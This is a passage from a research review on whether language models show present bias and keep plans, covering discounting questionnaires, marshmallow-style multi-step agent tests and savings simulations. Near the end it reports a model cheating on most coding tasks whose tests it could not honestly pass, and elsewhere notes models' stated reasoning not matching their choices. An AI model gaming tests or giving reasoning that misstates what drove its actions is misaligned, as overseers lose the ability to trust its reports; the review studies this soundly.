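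The explanation may not describe how the model reached its answers. But it shows that the model could connect the questions with published research on present bias, and a model with that knowledge can reproduce the expected pattern without any tendency to favour immediate rewards. A researcher can reduce this risk by placing the choice inside an ordinary task, such as deciding when to withdraw a project's budget, and avoiding the familiar "money now or money later" wording. If the agent switches to the sooner reward only when the offer looks like a psychology questionnaire, it is more likely to be imitating the published pattern.

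## Do language models show present bias when asked about money now or later?

Researchers have asked language models many of the questions that economists and psychologists use to measure human patience. Recent large models mostly give answers that imply low discount rates and little present bias, although small changes to a question can change the answers a lot. The studies in this section all recorded what a model said about a hypothetical offer, rather than a plan or a choice the model carried out, so they are only indirect evidence about whether agents keep plans.

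### Discount rates on a standard questionnaire

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* used the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, which Kris Kirby and colleagues had given to heroin users and to people who did not use drugs. Each of its 27 questions offers a choice between a smaller sum today and a larger one a week to several months later. The score is the hyperbolic discount rate k (per day) that fits the most answers. The last column of the table converts each score into the sum in 30 days that would be worth as much as $100 today.

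| Respondent | k per day | Sum in 30 days equal to $100 today |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | $104.80 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $107.50 |
| People who did not use drugs | 0.013 | $139.00 |
| Heroin users | 0.025 | $175.00 |

The two Qwen models, small open models from Alibaba, answered as a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances. When they answered as a heroin user instead, their discount rate, k, rose about 1.6-fold. Among the human participants, k was roughly twice as high for heroin users as for people who did not use drugs. Even in the heroin-user role, both models had a k well below that of the people who did not use drugs.

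The same models that looked more patient than people by the first method looked less patient by a second. For each question, the researchers fixed the immediate sum and the delay, then searched for the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, at which the model changed its answer. With the ordinary persona and one-word answers, the median k was 0.018 for Qwen3-4B and 0.057 for Qwen3-8B, both above the human 0.013.

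The medians are hard to compare because they include only the questions on which the search found a switching point, which were 26 of the 27 for the 4B model but only 8 for the 8B model. The study treats a missing switching point as a sign of extreme present bias, but that cannot always be right. In one condition, the 8B model had no switching point on 14 questions but had chosen the immediate money on only 5 of the original 27, so it had already chosen to wait on at least 9 of those 14.

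The study also counts an answer as incoherent if one extra dollar can reverse it, but any agent with a fixed discount rate and no choice noise has a point at which that happens. The spread of the switching points is better evidence of incoherence. The 4B model's switching points implied values of k as high as 0.657, more than 30 times the median, so no single discount rate describes its answers.

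### What written reasoning changed

The same researchers had each model answer some questions with a single word and others after a short passage of reasoning. With the ordinary persona, reasoning cut the number of questions on which the 4B model had a switching point from 26 to 10. The model often chose the money today no matter how large the later amount was. For example, it took $31 today over $620 in a week, explaining that immediate money could be useful for needs or opportunities. It had earlier turned down $85 in a week partly because of "potential inflation".

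Reasoning had a different effect on the 8B model. The number of switching points rose from 8 to 12 with the ordinary persona and from 9 to 13 with the heroin-user persona. When the model reasoned in writing with the heroin-user persona, it chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions, and its stated reason was often that waiting might help its recovery. Actual heroin users answered the opposite way, and the model was probably drawing on text about treatment and self-control. With the ordinary persona, its median k fell only slightly, from 0.057 to 0.046. The results therefore don't show that reasoning makes larger models more patient in general.

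The reasoning also did not always explain the answer. In one search, the 4B model chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days but switched to the later payment when it rose to $925, even though it gave almost the same argument for taking the money today both times. A researcher who treated an agent's reasoning as its plan could therefore record the wrong plan, so researchers should ask for the planned choice separately.

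### Choosing rewards that arrive too late

To carry out a plan to wait, an agent has to recognise whether a reward will arrive in time to be useful. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* tested this in 30 models, with 960 prompts each. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and a sum of $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Most prompts set a deadline of between one month and 50 years. With a deadline of one, two or five years, only the $20,000 can arrive in time.

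Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an updated version of Qwen3-4B, chose the ten-year reward in about half of these prompts. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, it changed its answer in at least 94 percent of cases, so it was following the order. The original model did worse with later deadlines. It chose the ten-year reward, which could not arrive before the deadline, in 55 percent of prompts with a one-year deadline and 92 percent with a five-year deadline. Claude Opus 4.7 never made this mistake, and GPT-5.4 made it in at most 3 percent of prompts.

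The larger reward arrives after exactly ten years, so a model that reasoned correctly about delivery would switch from the smaller reward to the larger one when the deadline reaches ten years. Claude models do this, so their abrupt switch is weak support for the study's doubt that they reason about delivery. A better reason for doubt is that the smaller Claude models started to follow the order of the options when the deadline was 20 or 50 years away and both rewards could arrive.

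Without a deadline, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the ten-year reward in 94 percent of prompts and GPT-5.4 in 88 percent. Even the smallest version of that reward, $100,000, is a return of about 18 percent a year on the $20,000, so these choices fit a low discount rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices depended on the order of the options. It chose the ten-year reward in 94 percent of prompts that listed it second and 17 percent of those that listed it first. Its overall rate of 55 percent could be mistaken for indifference, and an experiment with only one order would have found either great patience or great impatience.

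Neither reward in this test was available immediately, so the test cannot detect present bias. Its results are still relevant to whether agents keep their plans, because an agent that ignores delivery dates could abandon a sensible plan or keep a useless one, whatever its discount rate.

### Choosing on behalf of a user

*EconEvals* asked 16 models from 2024 and 2025 to choose for a user between $100 "right now" and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. The annual interest rate that best matched each model's answers ranged from 3.8 percent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with GPT-5 at 4.9 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 at 5.3 percent. These rates are similar to ordinary interest rates and investment returns, which may have influenced the answers.

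The researchers also tested whether the models could do the arithmetic. The prompt stated the interest rate the user wanted to apply, from 1 to 20 percent, and offered sums just above or below the break-even point. All 15 models in this test chose correctly at least 94 percent of the time, so miscalculation is unlikely to explain their answers in the main test. Giving the user any of 36 names also hardly changed the results.

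Present bias should produce a higher annual rate for short delays, because the factor β lowers the value of any later payment once, however long the delay. Five of the models show the range of patterns.

| Model | One month | Six months | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
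| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% |
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% |

Nine of the 16 models had their highest discount rate at one month, as present bias predicts, but five had it at five years. Gemini 3 Pro Preview has the most striking pattern, but the sums are small. With continuous compounding, its rates make $100 now equivalent to about $102.10 in a month or $112.70 in a year. A present-biased agent with β = 0.988 and a steady discount rate of 10.8 percent a year would give the same two amounts. That β matches the estimate by Augenblick and colleagues for people's choices about money over three weeks.

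With a β of 0.988, this agent would rarely break a plan. Suppose it plans in advance whether to take $100 in month 3 or a larger sum in month 4. It would abandon a plan to wait, and take the $100, only if the larger sum were between about $100.90 and $102.10. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives a β of about 0.999, which would almost never lead it to break a plan.

Even this small effect may not be present bias. *EconEvals* suggests that the models may be accounting for the trouble of dealing with a later payment. In one run, Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose $100 now over $105 in a month because the payer might default, the user might forget the claim, and $5 was not worth the effort. A fixed cost of about $1.20 for any later payment would fit the model's one-month and one-year answers as well as β = 0.988 does. Every question offers one payment immediately, so the answers cannot distinguish present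 bias from a fixed cost.

### Direct estimates of present bias

In *Artificial Finance*, Erdem and Ashok (2025) estimated β and δ for seven models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek R1. They asked each model what sum in one year (X) and what sum in ten years (Y) would be as attractive as $100 now. If the model discounts by the beta-delta formula, then 100 = β × δ × X and 100 = β × δ^10 × Y. Dividing one equation by the other gives δ = (X/Y)^(1/9), and the first equation then gives β = 100/(δX).

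The models had higher values of β and δ than people in almost all of the 53 countries in an earlier survey, which suggests less present bias and more patience. But Erdem and Ashok also report a β of 1.13 for Gemini and a δ above 1 for four models, which would mean that those four value a reward more the later it arrives. They conclude that the models reason poorly about time.

The median answers in the paper don't support a δ above 1. By the formula, δ can exceed 1 only if a model's answer is higher for a one-year wait than for a ten-year wait. The medians were $100 to $110 for one year and $150 to $310 for ten. Any combination of these gives a δ between 0.88 and 0.97.

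Gemini's β of 1.13 is easier to explain. The formulas give this value for answers of $100 in one year and $310 in ten, the lowest and highest medians in those ranges. An answer of $100 adds nothing for the first year of waiting. It may be a careless answer, which is a simpler explanation than a real tendency to give later rewards extra weight.

The method can also find present bias in an agent that has no special preference for immediate rewards. For example, an agent that discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.3 per year would ask for $130 in one year and $400 in ten, and the formulas would give it a β of 0.87. Its discount rate falls gradually over the decade, but the formulas use a constant rate after the present, so the decline shows up as a β below 1.

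The ten-year medians of the models' raw answers imply annual rates of about 4 to 11 percent, almost the same range that *EconEvals* found with different questions and mostly different models. This agreement is better evidence of patience than the estimates of β and δ are.

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied whether models have coherent preferences. It suggests that models' choices between immediate and later money fit a hyperbolic curve, which would explain higher discount rates at short delays. Some of the rates in *EconEvals* follow this pattern, but those of o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 do not.

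*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* came closer to testing for a preference reversal because it compared a near pair of dates with a far pair. It reports evidence of all 30 biases it tested, including hyperbolic discounting, in at least some of 20 models. However, a high bias score can reflect a very small shift. The score is calculated by measuring two answers from a reference point, then dividing the difference between them by the larger value. If one answer is at the reference point and the other is a single step away on the seven-point scale, the score is the highest possible.

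### Why earlier studies found impatient models

The first studies instead found that models were less patient than people. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023), Goli and Singh found that GPT-3.5 consistently preferred the earlier reward and that GPT-4, though less extreme, still discounted later rewards more steeply than people do. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), Ross, Kim and Lo asked models to choose between up to $1,000 now and $1,000 after a delay of one month to 50 years. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro all discounted the future more steeply than people.

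Only those three of the nine models in the second study passed its test of basic competence. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and two Llama 2 models failed because they sometimes chose $0 now over a positive sum later. No discount rate can explain that choice, so some of the apparent impatience of early models came from mistakes. In *EconEvals*, newer models generally gave more consistent answers.

Better models probably explain part of the change, but the studies also differ in other ways, including their human benchmarks. People usually discount large sums less steeply than small ones, so the $1,000 in *LLM economicus?* sets a higher standard of patience than the Kirby questionnaire, which mostly offers less than $100. A model with the same discount rate in both studies could therefore seem less patient than people in the first and more patient than people in the second.

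| Study | Sooner reward | Later reward | Whose choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goli and Singh | In a month or more | Larger sum, later | A survey respondent's |
| Ross and colleagues | Now | 1 month to 50 years | The model's own |
| Erdem and Ashok | Now | 1 or 10 years | The model's own |
| *EconEvals* | Now | 1 month to 5 years | A user's |
| *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, questionnaire | Today | 1 week to several months | An assigned persona's |
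| *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* | In 1 week | 4 weeks | Various assigned roles |

The last column matters because a model may give different answers for itself, for a user and for a typical person. A careful financial adviser would compare a later payment with market interest rates, and the rates in *EconEvals* look like that kind of advice. A model imitating a survey respondent may instead reproduce human impatience. Ross and colleagues found that GPT-4's choices about risk changed with a person's age in one way when it played that person and in another when it advised them. They did not repeat this comparison for choices about time.

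*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* gave 12 models different instructions, such as "you need to be future-oriented" or "you are a finance minister", then had them choose between 20 cents in four weeks and an amount up to 20 cents in one week. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and grok-3-mini shifted strongly in the direction of the instruction. Both became more patient when told they were finance ministers and less patient when told of a national disaster. GPT-4o sometimes became less patient when told to think about the future, while grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer under every instruction.

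The paper describes the disaster result as present bias, but its prompts delay the smaller payment by a week, so neither payment is immediate. People in a disaster may also have good reasons to want money sooner. The experiment shows that a sentence in the prompt can change some models' apparent patience, so an estimate from one role may not apply to another.

Goli and Singh found that the GPT models were more patient when asked in languages such as German and Mandarin, which often refer to the future without a future tense. The form of the question and the order of the options can have larger effects than the language, as the two scoring methods for Qwen and the answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6 show. No model appears in both *LLM economicus?* and *EconEvals*, so it is unclear how much of the difference in their results comes from newer models and how much from different questions.

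### What the answers imply about broken plans

An agent can be very impatient and still keep its plans, so the steep discounting in early findings does not mean that agents will break them. Drift or forgetting can also make a patient agent break its plan, even if its discount rate is as low as those in *EconEvals*.

An agent that always discounts hyperbolically from the present will reverse some of its choices. But a hyperbolic fit can't establish that an agent does this if every question offers one reward today, because the answers show only how the agent weighs future dates today, not whether those weights will change.

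For example, two agents might both discount like the earlier hyperbolic agent in month 0. Their answers and fitted curves are then identical, and both plan to wait for the 120 tokens in month 4. In month 3, the first agent measures delay from the new date and takes the 100 tokens. The second keeps the weights it gave each calendar date in month 0, so the 120 tokens are still worth slightly more to it and it waits.

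Choices made on a single date make it easier to infer whether a language model will later reverse a plan than whether a person will. If a model's parameters stay the same, fresh instances given the same prompt will give the same range of answers in June as in March. Suppose the model prefers 100 tokens now to 120 in a month, but also prefers 120 in four months to 100 in three. As long as the date itself makes no difference, a fresh instance in month 0 will plan to wait for the 120, and another in month 3 will take the 100. In Halevy's terms, the model satisfies time invariance but not stationarity, so it cannot be time-consistent.

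This inference requires questions about both near and far pairs of dates. Among the studies here, only *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* asked both. The inference also applies only to fresh instances, because an agent that reaches month 3 after a long task has other text in its context, perhaps including its own plan, and that text may make it more or less likely to wait.

Finally, none of the models in these studies gained or lost anything by answering. Choosing "$100 now" did not add money to an account or remove a later option. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes models would do what they say. That assumption needs to be tested separately for agents that can claim a reward.

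## Do agents keep waiting when they can take a smaller reward at any step?

In the marshmallow test, which Walter Mischel and his colleagues developed at Stanford University around 1970, a child can eat a treat at any time or wait for a larger one. Researchers at Carleton University in Canada adapted this test for language-model agents in two experiments. Most agents waited to the end, including nearly all of those without a character to play.

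Both experiments recorded executed choices, because taking the reward ended the run, but neither asked the agents for a plan.

### An earlier test with one question

In *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 a simpler version of this choice. GPT-4 played a child aged two to five who could have one candy now or two later. They collected ten answers for each age and each delay.

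| Janice's age | Waits 15 minutes | Waits 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Coletta and colleagues wanted to generate human-like behaviour for training simulated agents, so the answers mainly show how GPT-4 predicted children would behave. The researchers questioned whether a two-year-old would know the difference between 15 minutes and two hours. To check whether GPT-4 was only repeating the famous result, they replaced the later candy with bitter melon. Five-year-old Janice no longer waited, which suggests that the reward affected GPT-4's answers.

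A single answer settled the matter, so GPT-4 never had to go on waiting. The Carleton experiments added this part of the test.

### How the 20-step task works

Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026) describe the first experiment in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*. They extended it to more models in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*.

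According to the instructions, the agent has one marshmallow, which it can eat at any time, and will receive two if it waits for 20 minutes. The software displays the elapsed time at each step, starting at zero minutes at step 0 and adding one minute per step. Each time, the agent must answer either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating scores one point and ends the run, while waiting to the end scores two.

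The researchers varied four things:

- The agent's age: child, adult, senior or unspecified.
- Its attitude to sweets: it craved them, liked them, was neutral or had no stated attitude.
- Its company: it was alone, or it could see the choices of the other agents in a group of six.
- Its self-questioning: before answering, it either had to ask itself a question or was free to do so.

These make 64 combinations (4 × 4 × 2 × 2), and both experiments used all of them.

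The researchers analysed the results with methods from medical studies of how long patients survive. A survival curve shows the share of agents still waiting after each step. The hazard at a step is the chance that an agent that has waited until then takes the marshmallow. If 125 of 1,000 agents take it at the first step, the hazard there is 12.5 percent and the curve falls to 87.5 percent. If 7 of the remaining 875 take it at the next step, the hazard is 0.8 percent.

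### One model in 19,200 runs

The first experiment used only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from Google. The agent took the marshmallow at the first opportunity in 12.5 percent of runs. By the end, it had taken the marshmallow in 24.1 percent of runs and waited for both in the other 75.9 percent. More than half of the runs in which it didn't wait therefore ended at the first decision. After that, the chance that an agent still waiting would take the marshmallow averaged about 0.75 percent per step.

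The character an agent played had by far the largest effect. Manakina and colleagues compared the odds of taking the marshmallow at a step, which are the chance of taking it divided by the chance of waiting. These odds were 66 times as high for children and 7.6 times as high for seniors as for adults. They were about 33 times as high for agents that craved sweets as for neutral ones. When the researchers specified neither an age nor an attitude, close to 100 percent of agents waited to the end.

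The overall rate of 24.1 percent therefore largely reflects which characters the researchers chose. Only one in 16 combinations of age and attitude left both unspecified, and a quarter of them told the agent to crave sweets. An agent that plays a child with a craving and eats the marshmallow is arguably following its instructions. Its choice is weak evidence of how the model would weigh rewards when it isn't playing a character.

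Requiring agents to question themselves raised their odds of taking the marshmallow at each step by 42 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 50 percent), although the researchers had expected it to help them wait. Of the agents that had to question themselves, 25.8 percent took the marshmallow, compared with 22.3 percent of those that could choose whether to. Nearly two-thirds of this gap had already appeared at the first decision, where the rates were 13.6 and 11.4 percent.

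Manakina and colleagues suggest that early deliberation may draw attention to the temptation. The prompt's instruction to use the questions to "validate" decisions could also have contributed, by implying that waiting needed a justification. Neither experiment tested these explanations. Agents in the optional group could also question themselves, so the comparison does not show how agents would behave without self-questioning. Other forms of reflection may have different effects.

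### Eight models in 84,540 runs

The second experiment used eight models and found a similar pattern. About 6.2 percent of agents took the marshmallow at the first decision, and few did at any later step. The odds ratio for required self-questioning was only 1.10. Children again had higher odds of taking the marshmallow than adults, but by a factor of 8.7, compared with 66 in the first experiment.

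*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* reports that 14,025 agents, or 17.6 percent, took the marshmallow, but 14,025 of 84,540 is 16.6 percent. The higher figure appears to be an average over all the combinations of model and condition, with each combination weighted equally regardless of its number of runs. The paper's completion rates, averaged the same way, are 82.72 percent for agents with visible peers and 82.18 percent for isolated ones. Their midpoint is 82.45 percent, which leaves 17.55 percent that took the marshmallow.

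The table shows the number of these agents for each model. It leaves out 245 agents whose stated reasons did not fit the paper's categories.

| Model | Agents that took the marshmallow | When the hazard was highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 15 | Low throughout |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 267 | Low throughout |
| Qwen3-235B | 934 | Classed as both low throughout and early |
| Devstral Small | 1,183 | Early and late |
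| GPT-OSS-20B | 1,363 | Early |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,123 | Early and late |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 3,350 | Early, but varying with the condition |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4,545 | Early |

These counts cannot be converted into rates, because the paper does not give the number of runs for each model and the numbers were probably unequal. The Gemini runs seem to come from the first experiment, in which 4,619 agents took the marshmallow, slightly more than the 4,545 in the table. Both papers also report exactly 15 invalid runs. If the runs are the same, the second experiment does not independently confirm the first, although its other seven models are new evidence.

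The models differed too much for the pooled rate to describe a typical language model. GPT-4o mini almost never took the marshmallow, even though it played the same characters as the others. Size does not explain the ranking either, since DeepSeek 3.1 is one of the largest models in the table. All eight models are old by late-2026 standards. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku date from 2024, and several others were small even when released.

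### Whether visible peers matter

The two papers report different results on the effect of seeing other agents' choices. In the first, the odds of taking the marshmallow at each step were 22 percent lower for isolated agents than for those with visible peers. In the second, the odds ratio was 0.99, not statistically distinguishable from no effect.

Even in the first experiment, seeing peers had little effect on how many agents waited to the end. Of the isolated agents, 76.3 percent did, compared with 75.4 percent of those that could see their peers. The odds ratio compares agents with the same character at the same step, so it can be well below 1 even when the totals hardly differ. In the second experiment, agents that could see their peers were slightly more likely to wait. If that experiment includes the Gemini runs, the other models must have diluted or offset the effect found in Gemini.

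Peers may still have influenced individual runs. The statistical models in both papers don't distinguish between an agent that sees five others waiting and one that sees five others eating. In the second experiment, 5 percent of the agents that took the marshmallow with peers present gave their peers' behaviour as the reason.

### Why discounting cannot explain late taking

The wait for the second marshmallow shrinks at every step, from 20 minutes at step 0 to one minute at step 19, while the first marshmallow is always available immediately. The table shows what two marshmallows are worth to four agents that discount rewards for each minute of delay, on a scale where one marshmallow now is always worth 1.

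| Agent | Step 0 | Step 10 | Step 19 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.98 | 1.34 | 1.63 | 1.96 | Waits to the end |
| Exponential, δ = 0.95 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 1.90 | Takes one at step 0 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.03 | 1.25 | 1.54 | 1.94 | Waits to the end |
| Present-biased, β = 0.7, δ = 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.14 | 1.37 | Takes one at step 0 |

The value of waiting rises from left to right in every row. If an agent is moved only by discounting and prefers to wait at step 0, it will prefer waiting even more strongly at every later step, so such agents take the marshmallow either immediately or not at all. This holds for all three formulas, so present bias cannot explain why an agent waits ten minutes and then gives in.

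Impatience could explain taking the marshmallow at step 0, but only if it is extreme. An agent that discounts exponentially would need a rate above 3.4 percent per minute, which would be hard to reconcile with the low discount rates that recent models show in questionnaires about money.

Constant doubt that the second marshmallow will arrive doesn't explain late taking either, because it lowers the value of waiting by the same proportion at every step. Uncertainty about the length of the wait could explain late taking in other settings, but the Carleton agents knew the length and saw a message at every step showing how much had passed. *Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification* shows that people with stable preferences and accurate judgments may sensibly give up when they don't know when a reward will come. For example, someone who has waited half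 an hour for a bus may conclude that it isn't coming soon.

One of GPT-4o mini's 15 cases shows how poorly discounting fits. The agent was playing an adult, alone in a room, with a neutral attitude to sweets. It waited until minute 17 and then ate the marshmallow, three minutes before the larger reward was due. An exponential discounter would prefer the marshmallow at that point only if it discounted by more than 20 percent per minute, and at that rate it would have eaten it at step 0.

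#### Noise over 20 decisions

Random errors could make an agent take the smaller reward after it has waited for some steps, even if errors were rare at any single step. Suppose an agent preferred to wait at every step but had a constant 1 percent chance of taking the smaller reward by mistake. It would complete 20 steps with a probability of 0.99^20, or 81.8 percent. About 18 percent of its runs would end early, which is close to the total in the second experiment.

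The task also makes random errors look like impatience. An agent that takes the marshmallow by mistake ends the run, but one that waits by mistake can still take it a step later, so that error goes undetected. A test with one plan and one later choice would show switches in both directions.

However, a constant chance of slipping at each step does not fit the details of the results. Agents would then take the marshmallow almost equally often at every step, but in both experiments they took it far more often at the first decision than later. The same chance should also affect agents with no assigned character, but almost all of them waited to the end. If 99 percent of them waited, their chance of slipping was only about 0.05 percent per step.

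The sampling settings in the second experiment also prevented the agent from picking a very unlikely answer by chance. At each point in the text, the model could choose only from the most probable continuations, up to a combined probability of 70 percent. If "I wait" had a 99 percent chance when the agent wrote its answer, the software would never have selected "I eat the marshmallow". Any random variation must have come from the reasoning before the answer.

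#### Role-play and drift

Role-play fits the results better. A model playing a child who craves sweets could plausibly have the child hold out for a while and then eat the marshmallow. Small differences in the model's reasoning could then determine whether the child eats it at minute 3 or minute 12. Noise would still contribute, but mainly when the character makes waiting and eating about equally likely.

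Drift may partly explain why the hazard rose again in the last six steps for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small. But "I wait" answers also accumulated in the context. Language models tend to continue patterns in their context, so these earlier answers could make another "I wait" more likely. The low hazard in the middle of most runs may partly reflect this repetition rather than patience.

#### The missing plan

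The task starts too late to record a preference reversal. If the researchers had questioned the present-biased agent in the table one minute before it received the marshmallow, it would have valued one marshmallow at 0.69 and two at 0.92, so it would have planned to wait. A minute later, it would have valued them at 1 and 0.93 and taken the single marshmallow. The experiments would record only that it took the marshmallow at step 0, which an agent that had always intended to take it would also do.

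An additional question before step 0, asking how long the agent expects to wait, could distinguish these two agents. Later in the run, answering "I wait" commits the agent to only one more minute and doesn't show how long it expects to continue.

### What agents wrote before taking the marshmallow

In the second experiment, the researchers also examined the reasoning each agent wrote just before it took the marshmallow. They developed seven categories of reasons from 100 examples, and Gemini 3.0 Flash sorted all 14,025 texts into them. Two of the researchers checked 200 of the texts and mostly agreed with Gemini (a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

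Craving was the most common reason, at 37 percent, followed by weighing costs and benefits, at 34 percent. The mix changed over the run:

| Stated reason | Steps 0–5 | Steps 14–19 |
|---|---|---|
| Impulse or craving | 42.6% | 16.0% |
| Fatigue | not reported | 19.7% |
| Costs and benefits | not reported | 42.4% |

The late appeals to costs and benefits are odd, because the balance most clearly favours waiting at that point. Fatigue is also an unconvincing cause, since nothing in the task tires a language model. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* offers two likelier explanations: the models have learned how people talk about waiting, and a context that records many elapsed minutes makes talk of tiredness a natural continuation.

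The reasons agents gave also varied with the characters they were assigned. Among agents playing children, 54 percent cited a craving and 12 percent cited costs and benefits, compared with 19 percent and 64 percent among those playing seniors. This is further evidence that the models were writing what such a person might say, which makes these stated reasons a poor guide to what caused the choice.

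#### Denser reasoning and self-contradiction

The paper also reports that agents contradicted themselves more often when their reasoning was denser, meaning it had more words such as "because", "if" and "but" per 100 words. A text counted as self-contradictory if one phrase favoured waiting and another favoured eating.

In the quarter of texts with the least dense reasoning, 0.43 percent contained a contradiction. The rates in the next three quarters were 1.54, 1.15 and 1.89 percent. The correlation between density and contradiction was only 0.04, so density barely predicts whether a particular text contradicts itself.

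The two measures also overlap. "It would be better to wait, but I'll eat it now" counts as a contradiction, and it contains two of the words that raise the density score. Differences between models could explain some of the correlation too. Devstral Small wrote about 9 percent of the texts but nearly a third of the contradictory ones, and its reasoning was denser than average. Since the analysis left out every agent that waited to the end, it cannot show whether denser reasoning makes an agent more likely to give in.

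The contradiction rates help establish when agents gave in. They were 0.8 percent in steps 0–5, 2.1 percent in the middle of the run and 2.8 percent in steps 14–19, but only about 1.25 percent overall. For the overall rate to be that low, roughly 65 to 80 percent of the decisions to take the smaller reward must have come in the first six steps. So the paper is probably wrong that the median agent that gave in did so after about 17 steps. That figure also conflicts with the reported average wait of 16.5 steps across all agents, because the average would have been above 17 if half of those that gave in had lasted 17 steps.

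### Evidence from 2026 models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the 20-step task with 2026 models. The nearest equivalent is a pilot study, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026), which asked 13 models whether they would prefer one candy now or three in two days. All 13 chose to wait. When told they were under pressure and did not want to wait, all 13 chose the single candy.

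Ozer and Nti do not treat this switch as a finding, because the prompt had specified the models' preferences. The same objection applies to the Carleton agents with a craving for sweets. The candy question also required only one hypothetical answer, so it did not record agents waiting or carrying out a choice.

The study's main experiment is more relevant to a task that repeats the same question. Seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, answered the Kirby questionnaire, which offers choices between less money now and more money later. Adding a sentence about being under pressure raised the estimated discount rate 2.8-fold in a fresh conversation and 12.6-fold when the models had already answered the questions once in the same conversation. Ozer and Nti suggest that a model interprets a repeated question as a request for a different answer.

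If that is right, asking an agent 20 times whether it still wants to wait could itself encourage it to stop. Ozer and Nti did not test repeated questions without the sentence about pressure, so the effect of repetition alone is unknown. The low hazard after step 0 in the Carleton experiments suggests that this effect was small for most of those models.

The unanimous preference for waiting may not carry over to agents carrying out tasks either. In the same study, GPT-5.6 Sol rejected a shortcut in all 200 written dilemmas but cheated in 103 of 120 coding tasks whose tests it could not pass honestly. The dilemmas and coding tasks differed in many ways, but the result is a reason not to predict step-by-step behaviour from a single answer.

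Recent agents often stop long tasks early. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) reports that on AutoLab, a benchmark of long tasks, 65.6 percent of runs ended because the agent stopped, typically after using 32 percent of its budget. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro typically stopped after 21 percent, while some other models used the whole budget.

This resembles the marshmallow task only loosely, because the agents were not offered a smaller reward for stopping. They tended to stop soon after submitting work for grading, whether or not it had improved their score. On AutoLab, the last submission before stopping was the run's best so far only 26 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the same runs' other submissions. These agents seem to have treated submitting work as the end of the job, which is a different failure from impatience. The marshmallow task could not detect this failure because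 it has no submissions.

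## Do agents save and invest as they said they would?

Saving involves a series of choices, unlike the marshmallow test, which ends when the agent takes the marshmallow. An agent that wants a large sum later has to set money aside month after month, and it can fall behind, catch up or change the amount. Researchers have placed language-model agents in simulated labour markets, towns and businesses where they can save or invest, sometimes for a simulated year. The simulations record the agents' choices in detail, and in several of them the agents also write down plans. However, no one appears to have published a measure of how far agents' saving or investment departs from their own plans. Most results compare agents with other models, fixed rules or an optimal policy, which shows how well an agent invests but not whether it follows its plan.

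### Four departures from the same savings plan

Suppose an agent earns 300 tokens a month and needs 600 at the end of month 6 to renew a software licence. It has no savings in month 0, so it plans to save 100 a month and spend the other 200. The table shows what four agents with this plan might save each month, rounded to the nearest token.

| What goes wrong | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 | Total |
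|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias, β = 0.7 | 33 | 54 | 78 | 106 | 140 | 188 | 600 |
| Arithmetic error in month 3 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 520 |
| Income halves in month 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 150 | 150 | 600 |
| Agent forgets the target after month 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 |

The agent with present bias is naive. The example assumes that its δ is 1 and that the value of a month's spending is the logarithm of the amount, so each extra token spent in a month adds less value than the one before. The agent can spend 1,200 tokens over the six months, which is its income minus the 600 for the licence. In month 0, all six months are in the future, so it weighs them equally and plans to spend 200 in each. In month 1, the current month counts in full and each later month counts only 0.7 times as much. The agent now prefers to spend 1,200/(1 + 5 × 0.7), or 267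 tokens, which leaves 33 to save. It plans to make up the difference by saving 113 a month from then on, but in month 2 it saves only 54. It reaches 600 only because it cannot do without the licence, and this leaves it 112 tokens to spend in month 6.

The agent that makes an arithmetic error checks its progress in month 3, when it still has to save 400 tokens in four months. It miscounts the remaining months as five and lowers its monthly deposit to 80 tokens, so it ends up 80 tokens short even though its preferences never changed.

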